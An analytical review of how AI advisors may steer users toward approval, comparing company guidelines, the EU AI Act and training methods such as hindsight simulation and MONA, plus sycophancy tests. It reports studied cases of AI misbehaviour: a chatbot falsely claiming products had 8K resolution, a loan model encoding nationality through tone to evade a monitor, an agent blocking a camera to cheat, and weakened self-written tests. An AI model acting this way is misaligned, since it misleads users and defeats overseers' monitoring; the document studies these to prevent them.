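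*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to steering. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which will fail people in situations they did not foresee. OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that substitutes the model's judgment for the person's. The model may consider how the user would respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or more time to think, and may bring these up. But it must not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

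So OpenAI gives later endorsement a modest role. The model uses its forecast of what the user will endorse as a reason to ask a question, and the user decides the answer. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives an example. A user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate lava cake. Placing the order without comment ignores her earlier request, and refusing gives it too much weight. The model should ask whether she means this as an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

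The lava cake example is sensible but rather easy, because the user had stated her longer-term wish in advance, whereas Joan has left no such instruction about her knee. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example seems to have this problem.

OpenAI's rule on objectivity is more useful for Joan. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model approaches questions objectively by default. Users and developers can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This directly forbids using a prediction of approval to decide what an answer says. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, used the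 phrase "avoiding steering users with an agenda", which better describes pushing an agenda on users than catering to them.

The rules on memory also support asking about aims first. The 日本時事新聞 report says the model must distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred. An advisor that followed this rule would not record Joan's leaning toward surgery as a settled aim.

OpenAI is looser about wording. It has retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and Newsroom America reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Adapting length or warmth is harmless, but the order and emphasis of an answer are also partly matters of style. A model that learns which honest wording a user prefers has nearly learned which one will get her to agree.

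Under the value of care, OpenAI asks the model to follow the social and professional norms of the setting. This could bring a doctor's duty of balance into a chat about surgery, but it doesn't settle which norms apply. In New Zealand, for example, the law bars health practitioners from raising assisted dying with patients. A chatbot talking to a dying patient there would have to work out whether it should also avoid raising the subject.

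These are also statements of intent, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes closest to a rule of establishing aims first. Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's immediate desires, underlying goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. If someone wants their code fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude can voice its concerns but should fix it their way. Like OpenAI, Anthropic tells its model not to assume too much about what people "really" want, and to ask when a request is ambiguous.

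Claude should avoid sycophancy and not encourage people to rely on it against their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it. This test of later endorsement has the weakness that Carroll and colleagues identified, since a person who has handed every decision to Claude for a year may endorse that arrangement too.

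Anthropic partly answers the problem by asking Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, a standard that does not depend on the user's later opinion. People generally regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. A flattering advisor would fail this standard even if its user had come to love the flattery. The standard is vague, however, and cultures differ about when guidance becomes paternalism.

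The constitution's aim that people leave a conversation "feeling better off" fits less well. The surrounding text explains that Anthropic means the effect a trusted friend has, and warns against technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms their long-term ones. Even so, how someone feels as she leaves is close to what a satisfaction survey measures. Joan might feel worse after an honest account of the stiffness, and a developer who rewarded an AI for leaving people "feeling better off" would again be training it for approval.

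Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic imposes a duty of candour by ruling out deliberately vague answers meant to placate people. It also uses the disclosure rule, sensibly, as a warning rather than a complete test. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic treats that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

A rule against steering could conflict with instructions from businesses that build products on Claude. Claude should generally follow those instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose assistant must not discuss the weather, perhaps to avoid seeming to predict delays. A clinic that sells knee operations might ask its assistant to discuss only surgery. Anthropic gives businesses less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm rises, and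 businesses can't remove some protections for users, so the assistant might not follow the clinic's instruction. But it would have to judge how much harm leaving out an alternative to surgery could do.

### The EU's prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and sets a minimum that companies cannot waive. It prohibits AI systems that use techniques people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The prohibition applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

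An advisor that talks the user into C by hiding its drawbacks might meet all these conditions if C does her serious harm. An advisor that recommends B almost certainly doesn't, because she was likely to choose B anyway. Joan's catering chatbot doesn't meet them either, because Joan already wanted the operation.

The prohibition covers a technique's effects as well as its aims, which suits systems that may not have aims in the ordinary sense. It is less clear how a court would treat a habit of wording that training produced unintentionally, because manipulative techniques must be purposeful to be covered. The article is best understood as a ban on the most harmful ways of shaping approval. It has more force than the companies' documents because the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

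### Should an advisor hold back what the user won't welcome?

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, offers text that a developer could add to such a document. The note is tentative and based on a couple of days' work. Its author imagined people asking for advice on important decisions, wrote the answers an AI should ideally give, and compared them with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

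In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after seeing worrying signs in its latest model. Forethought wanted the advisor to ask whether pausing and carrying on were the only options, and whether one person should decide alone. The existing chatbots mostly gave detailed strategic advice and rarely questioned how the decision was being made.

The draft tells the AI, "you do not push users toward any particular view or decision." It also tells the AI to voice disagreement openly and avoid sycophancy. But other instructions depend on how the AI expects the user to react. The AI should decide whether to raise a new consideration partly by how receptive she is likely to be, and should hold back if it expects her to find the point "preachy, agenda-driven, or irrelevant". It should not question how she frames the decision if it expects that to frustrate her. As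 a general test, it should ask, "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?"

These instructions again let predicted approval influence what the advisor says. Suppose two women have the same knee problem and aims as Joan, but one enjoys having her thinking challenged and the other resents it. An advisor following the draft might ask only the first how she would manage with a stiff knee. Because the women differ only in their predicted reactions, the difference in what they hear would come from those predictions.

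The test of whether the user would be thankful includes gratitude in hindsight, so it allows the AI to raise some unwelcome points. But predicting later gratitude has the same problems as predicting later endorsement, and a model trained on thumbs-up ratings has had far more practice at predicting immediate thanks. Forethought partly offsets this by instructing the AI to question the framing more readily when the decision is consequential, and usually to speak up if a person of integrity would feel obliged to. Joan's operation might well qualify. However, the instruction to hold back comes straight after the one about integrity and begins with "But", so a model could easily read it as overriding the integrity instruction.

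Forethought has good reasons for its goal. Advice is useful only if users listen to it, and in the three-treatment example the user is better off when the advisor argues for A more effectively. If an advisor raises every ethical consideration, users will soon skip its answers or switch to a more agreeable chatbot. Complaints about preachiness are also often fair. A user who asked about a spreadsheet and got a moral lecture has a legitimate complaint, and her likely irritation is evidence that the ethical point doesn't belong there. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI likewise tells its model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

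An advisor can even be non-directive by holding back a concern. In another scenario, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise, given that the senator wants bills that can pass and will play well with voters. A pandemic preparedness bill meets neither criterion, but Forethought thinks the advisor should mention that it may be important. This concern is the advisor's rather than the senator's, so an advisor that left it out would be keeping to the senator's aims.

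It therefore makes sense to treat the two kinds of point differently. If a fact bears on the user's own aims, as stiffness does for a gardener, the advisor may use its forecast of her reaction to decide how gently and briefly to mention the fact, but not whether to mention it. If the point concerns society at large, the advisor may reasonably decide whether to raise it based on her likely interest, unless other people face serious harm. Forethought's sample answer to the aide is a good example. The advisor first answers the question, then says it will flag something separately, admits that the pandemic bill isn't a political winner, explains why it could still matter, and returns to the original request.

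Even Forethought's sample answers show how hard it is to avoid steering users. In one, a product manager wants more meaningful work, and the advisor lists four things "meaningful" might mean. It says there are good resources for exploring the two that lead toward mission-driven organisations, but offers nothing similar for the two about ownership and building things. The tilt is slight, but it is in the direction Forethought wanted, since the note's author had hoped chatbots would say more about doing good through one's career.

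Another sample answer handles the same difficulty better. An executive at an AI company must divide computing power among several teams. The advisor leans toward giving the safety team more, and says it is partly considering the benefit to society, not only the company's near-term priorities. The executive can then discount that part of the advice. When he does, and asks for help justifying a small allocation for the safety team, the advisor states its disagreement once and helps him explain the decision honestly.

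### Which professional rules the documents adopt

The four documents take up the professions' rules on balance, initiative, interest and candour to different degrees.

| Document | Balance | Initiative | Interest | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Objective by default; brief trade-offs when users would want to compare | Raise overlooked consequences, but don't lecture | Put users' benefit before revenue, according to OpenAI's own explanation | Don't infer a perspective from what users want to hear |
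| Anthropic's constitution | Balanced information on contested questions | Point out problems the user didn't ask about | Don't optimise for engagement; businesses may restrict topics | No sycophancy or placating vagueness |
| Forethought's draft | Suggest options the user has missed | Raise important points openly, unless they would seem preachy | Be open about the advisor's own concerns | Disagree directly, without lecturing |
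| Article 5(1)(a) | Only where an omission amounts to harmful deception | None | None | None |

The companies and Forethought take the opposite approach to initiative from New Zealand's law on assisted dying. They want the advisor to bring up what the user has missed, and worry mainly that it will do so too often. That seems right for a chatbot, whose users may have no other advisor to tell them what they missed.

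### When refusing to recommend fails the user

The documents also offer little support for an advisor that never makes recommendations. Anthropic writes that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and Forethought tells the AI to give a recommendation if the user asks for one and the AI has enough context.

An advisor most clearly fails people by refusing to recommend an option when one is best across a wide range of values. In the example, A is the best treatment for anyone who gives movement more than 36% of the weight. The advisor doesn't need to know whether the user's figure is 50% or 80%, so a question or two about her daily life may be enough. If it then lists three treatments and tells her the choice is personal, it withholds a conclusion that follows from her answers. This does more harm to someone who turned to a chatbot because she couldn't afford a professional, since she can't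 ask a doctor what the list means.

An advisor has good reason not to make a recommendation when it doesn't yet know the user's aims, when she has said she doesn't want an opinion, or when the decision depends on values she is still working out, as with a predictive test for Huntington's disease. Even then, it should explain why it isn't recommending anything. Some clients of genetic counsellors took neutrality as a sign that the counsellor was hiding bad news, and a chatbot's user could make the same mistake.

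## Which training methods and tests could enforce such a rule?

A model's guidelines can prohibit steering, but training that rewards approval will keep teaching the model to break that rule. To enforce it, a developer needs a reward that steering doesn't increase and tests of whether the trained model still steers.

### Ratings given after the consequences

If Joan rates the advice at the end of the conversation, the advisor can earn a better rating by making her too optimistic. A rating given two years later would depend more on how her knee turned out.

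Developers can't wait two years for each rating, and they shouldn't let people have bad operations just to find out which advice was bad. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead, a method called hindsight simulation. After a conversation, an AI model predicts what the user would do and how it would turn out, and the rater sees the prediction before giving a rating. The prediction may be wrong, but the advisor can't improve the predicted result of an operation by describing it more attractively, so exaggeration no longer raises the rating.

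Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots to help simulated customers choose products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, each customer needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products had it. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature and up to 1 if it had it, with the cheapest suitable product scoring highest. Buying nothing scored 0. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the researchers used hindsight simulation instead, both satisfaction and scores rose.

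AI models supplied the training ratings, but the researchers then tested the shop chatbots on 200 people. Each person rated the chatbot twice, and between the two ratings, those who had bought a product learned whether it was suitable.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
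| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who surveyed people only at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot.

Predicting how Joan's knee will feel in two years is much harder than checking a television's resolution. If the simulation underestimates stiffness, the rater will reward bad advice, even though the advisor has no incentive to make the error worse. But a simulation could show Joan how both the operation and the exercises would turn out, and she can never see both in real life.

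Hindsight training seems to reduce catering less. On a sycophancy benchmark where lower scores are better, the hindsight-trained model scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 before training and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings. In the three-treatment example, a user who gets B may stay fairly content with it and never learn that A was better. The customers' requirements also stayed fixed, so the experiment didn't test what happens when living with a choice changes what someone wants.

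Sharma and colleagues suggest changing what the reward measures as well as when, so that it rewards the user's ability to decide for herself. They generated several replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Sometimes that reply could weaken users' control over their own judgments, even when better alternatives were available. Developers would have to define the user's ability to decide carefully. Sharma and colleagues count a direct answer to a value question as potentially disempowering, but a model that avoided all such answers would sometimes fail people who need a recommendation.

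### An overseer who judges each step in advance

An advisor can also steer over several steps. It might lead Joan to decide that pain matters most by asking how badly she slept, and then recommend C. In ordinary reinforcement learning, her approval at the end also rewards the opening question. The model can therefore learn to ask that question because it leads to approval, even if nobody reviewing the conversation notices anything wrong.

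*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) breaks this connection. An overseer, either a person or an AI model, judges how useful each step looks for what comes later. This judgment must not depend on what happens next, and training rewards the step only for the judgment and any immediate result. The question about sleep would earn a reward only if the overseer thought it was a good question, whatever Joan said afterwards. The paper calls the overseer's judgment "approval", but it is different from Joan's approval, and the method works against steering only if the overseer doesn't simply predict hers.

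The idea goes back to the approval-directed agents that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length. An agent that tries to obtain high ratings later has a reason to deceive the overseer, since successful deception would raise its ratings. An approval-directed agent has less reason to deceive, because an overseer who understood the plan in advance would reject it. Similarly, a student who admires an honest teacher may refuse to cheat even when the teacher would never find out, because imagining the teacher's disapproval is enough to stop them.

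One of the three experiments in *MONA* shows how training can teach a model to shape wording. An AI model summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor didn't penalise. It credited a Welsh woman who earned $355 more than she spent in a year with a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote of an English woman with identical finances that her "extremely low margin needs careful consideration". With the new method, changing the nationality no longer affected the decisions.

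In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that bad programs could pass. With the new method, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

However, Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent sycophancy within a single answer. If the overseer likes "go ahead" as much as Joan does, the model will learn to say it. The model also has an incentive to make its steps look better to the overseer than they are. A clinician who knows Joan's aims but not her leaning would probably be a better overseer than Joan or an ordinary rater.

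They also object to using hindsight. In the loan experiment, they rewarded each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model would make after reading it, and the model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. Hindsight simulation has a similar weakness. The simulated user reads the advice before deciding what to do, so the advisor can still gain by influencing that decision. This may matter little when someone is buying a television, but more when an advisor talks to the same person every day. Ratings given after the consequences therefore seem better suited to single recommendations, and judgments made in advance to long conversations.

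### What advance approval costs

An overseer can reward only what looks good to them. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Training that relied on people judging moves in advance would probably never have taught AlphaGo that move. They expect the method to reduce performance in this way. They designed it for future systems whose strategies people can't follow and don't recommend it for current ones.

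This drawback seems smaller for advice than for Go or scientific research, because Joan needs reasons she can follow. But an overseer with outdated medical knowledge would hold back a better-informed advisor, and no overseer could usefully judge a plan based on ideas they have never encountered.

People also can't judge every step of a model's training, so developers would need an AI model that imitates the overseer. The imitation will sometimes be wrong, and the advisor may learn to exploit its mistakes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested such imitations in a small computer game where an AI is supposed to push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. With ordinary training, the AI cheated 91.5% of the time. With perfect advance judgments, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best imitation, it also never cheated,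 but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

The imitation runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original research. The AI may not have trained long enough to learn the task or how to cheat. Heath's result therefore leaves open whether an imitation can be both safe and useful.

### No reward for changing the user

A third method aims to stop an advisor from making its user easier to please. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) separates the parts of the world that an AI may change to earn reward from "delicate" parts, which it may not. A part is delicate if nobody can easily say what it should be and deliberate influence could easily do harm, as with a person's preferences. The AI still affects those preferences, but training calculates its reward as if they had developed without its influence.

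In the three-treatment example, an advisor could score 77.5 points by lowering the weight the user gives to movement from 60% to 10% and then recommending C. If she would have kept the 60% weight without the advisor's influence, this plan scores only 40 points under the path-specific method, so the advisor does better by recommending A, which scores 70. If her weights change for another reason, such as a new diagnosis, the method lets the advisor take the change into account.

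Deciding what her preferences would have been is difficult. A developer can use her initial preferences, forecast how they would normally change, or simulate her life with a trustworthy default advisor. Simulation is the best option in principle but is hard to check, because experiments generally can't reveal these effects over more than one step.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on simulated users who became more interested in whatever topics a recommendation system showed them. The method slowed but didn't stop the drift in their preferences, and it didn't make the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change people therefore doesn't prevent ordinary use from changing them. An advisor that often discusses pain with Joan might make her think about pain more, even if it gains nothing by doing so.

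Later research has shown more clearly how hard it is to choose a reference point. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 comparison of eight standards found serious drawbacks in all of them. *MONA* avoids this choice, and the need to simulate unaffected preferences, by giving no reward for anything that happens after a step, including changes in the user. Nobody appears to have tried the path-specific method on a chatbot that gives personal advice.

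### Reversing the user's leaning

None of these methods guarantees an honest advisor, so developers also need to test the finished model. They can test for catering with paired prompts like those of Conlon and Schwardmann, which keep the facts the same and reverse the user's leaning.

Suppose a researcher writes 100 such pairs and the recommendation differs between the two versions in 30 of them. In 26 of those, the advisor recommends what each user wants, and in the other four it recommends the opposite. Random variation in the model's answers should produce about as many changes toward what users want as away from it, so about 22 of the 30 changes probably reflect the user's leaning. This is good evidence that the leaning affects the advice, but it doesn't show that the advisor was catering to the user in those 22 cases.

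A good advisor would also make some of these changes, because a leaning can reveal what someone values. Suppose that, knowing only the medical facts, an advisor thinks waiting is better for 60% of people like Joan. Suppose also that 30% of those who would do better to wait lean toward surgery, compared with 60% of those who would do better with surgery. If Joan leans toward surgery, the chance that waiting is better for her falls to 43%:

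(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.43

The advisor would then be right to recommend surgery, unless it can find out more. Now suppose Joan says she minds stiffness more than pain, and the chance that waiting is better for someone with that priority is 90%. Even if her leaning is as informative as before, the chance falls only to 82%, so the advisor should still recommend waiting.

The researcher can therefore repeat the test with the user's aims stated in both versions. If the net number of changes falls from 22 to 6, the advisor may have been using the user's leaning as a clue to their values in up to 16 cases. The remaining six are much harder to defend. This split is approximate, because stating the aims might also discourage a model from catering to the user. The researcher should also compare the facts in each pair of answers, because Joan's leaning can justify a different recommendation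 but hardly ever a different estimate of the odds of stiffness.

### Taking both sides of a quarrel

Researchers can test advice on personal disputes by giving a model the same story from each side. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, took 1,591 Reddit posts in which forum members had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. They then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models told both people they were not in the wrong in 48% of disputes. The rates ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current chatbots.

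A model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score on this test. The rewritten stories may also make the other person more sympathetic, and users normally get a conversation instead of a one-word verdict. When the models could answer freely, they emotionally validated both people in 60% of the disputes and accepted both accounts without challenge in 76%. Validating both people may be fine, since both can be understandably upset.

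The results also show how hard it is to correct a model with instructions. When the researchers told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models stopped affirming users even when that was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" made them apply the instruction to nearly every answer or to almost none. Rewriting the user's question in the third person helped somewhat, but only reduced GPT-4o's rate of siding with both people from 40% to 35%.

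### Is the advisor seeking approval or just too easily convinced?

A model might follow a user's opinion because it treats any opinion as evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate this from deference to the user by asking each question in three versions, which give no opinion, an unnamed person's opinion, or the same opinion as the user's own. If the answer shifts more for the user than for the unnamed person, the extra shift is evidence of sycophancy. They found this extra shift on questions about morality, cultural norms and how conversations would end.

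They also trained models to change their estimates by the amount probability theory requires, given the models' earlier estimates. This reduced both sycophancy and inconsistency. But consistent reasoning can start from a wrong estimate, so a model that underestimates the risk of stiffness might pass the test and still mislead Joan.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested more directly whether models were seeking the user's approval. They gave recent OpenAI and Anthropic models factual questions along with a user's wrong answer, and told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. The user's mistake influenced the models about equally in both conditions. This suggests that much factual sycophancy doesn't depend on predicting how the user will react during the conversation. Training on approval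 could still have created the habit, and the result may not apply to personal advice, where there is more to gain by pleasing someone.

The same research shows why developers shouldn't aim for a model that never changes its answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. In half of these cases, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less likely to accept good corrections.

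Developers therefore also need to test for stubbornness. Alongside pairs that differ only in Joan's leaning, they could include pairs in which she mentions a new symptom or says she no longer gardens. A good advisor would rarely change its recommendation in the first kind of pair but often would in the second.

### Testing the wording

An advisor could recommend waiting in every version and still influence whether Joan approves. To test for this, a researcher can keep her facts, aims and leaning fixed and change only how she is likely to react. In one version she likes blunt answers, and in the other she says bad news upsets her. The advisor may use gentler words in the second version, but it should still mention stiffness and give the same odds. The researcher can check whether each material risk appears, how prominently, and with what figures. Other people can then estimate the risks from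 the answers. If one wording wins more approval but leaves readers with less accurate estimates, it probably isn't just a clearer explanation.

A test must check more than whether each sentence is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how examples chosen to match a user's belief can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose Joan is evenly split between thinking that the operation helps 80% of patients and thinking that it helps 50%. The advisor describes three patients whom the operation helped. If she assumes that they are a random sample, she should be 80% confident in the higher figure, since 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.5³) = 0.80. But if the advisor looked only for successes, she can learn almost nothing about the success rate from the three stories. A tester therefore needs to know how the advisor chose its examples, which the answer may not reveal.

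Testers can also code transcripts as Michie and colleagues did in genetic counselling, by counting pieces of advice, evaluations and selective reinforcement. Selective reinforcement is the most useful of these for detecting catering. If a chatbot praises Joan's reasoning whether she leans toward surgery or waiting, it is probably rewarding her for having an opinion. If it questions her only when she wants to wait, it may be pushing her toward surgery. Simple counts can't distinguish these patterns, so testers should compare transcripts from paired prompts.

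Coding can't easily detect a fact the advisor left out, and in the genetic counselling research the counts had no clear link to whether clients felt steered. An advisor may also influence users in different ways when its instructions change. *CogManip* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 hidden goals, such as steering the user toward an option or making the user more dependent, and the model's mix of manipulative strategies changed considerably. The paper warns that such goals may lead a model to replace openly manipulative arguments with subtler emotional pressure.

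### Following users for weeks

A follow-up test measures what happens to people after they get the advice. The researcher would record each person's aims beforehand, then ask some weeks later what they did, how it turned out and whether the advisor left out anything they wish they had known. The researcher could also explain how the advisor presented the options and ask whether they object. That last question comes closest to checking the last part of the combined rule, under which the advisor should reconsider if the user would object on learning how it had influenced them.

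Researchers should randomly assign people to different versions of the advisor, because otherwise those who got better advice may also have had easier problems. Even with random assignment, a few weeks is long enough to judge a difficult conversation with a sister but not a knee operation whose drawbacks appear after a year. People whose choices went badly may stop answering, and others will have grown used to the result. Comparing people's aims before and after the advice may reveal that an advisor changed what they care about, but it can't show whether the change was for the better.

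### Steering that is the same for everyone

A more basic weakness of paired prompts is that they miss steering that is the same for every user. Suppose training has taught an advisor to mention stiffness briefly at the end of every answer about knees, because most people like those answers better. It does this whether Joan leans toward surgery or waiting, and whether she is blunt or easily upset. Its answers don't change between versions of the prompt, so it passes every paired test even though it is influencing whether users approve.

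A researcher needs a standard from outside the model to find this kind of steering. Clinicians and patients could list the material risks before seeing any answers, much as the makers of decision aids do, and then check whether the advisor gives each risk enough space. The researcher could also compare answers from before and after training on approval. If a risk such as stiffness moves from the second sentence to the last and the medical evidence hasn't changed, the training is a likely cause.

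A randomised comparison can show whether the wording affects choices. Suppose 55% of people choose surgery after talking to the chatbot and 45% after using an independently tested decision aid. The difference shows that something in the presentation affects people's choices, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot is wrong, since the aid may have its own slant. Nobody would find this effect by examining one conversation or by reversing one user's leaning.

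Developers should also keep some of these tests out of training. Williams and colleagues found that adding safety data could improve a model's test scores without removing most of its harmful behaviour. The loan model also avoided its monitor's penalties while still using nationality. If developers reward an advisor for mentioning stiffness, it may learn to do so in a way that users don't remember.
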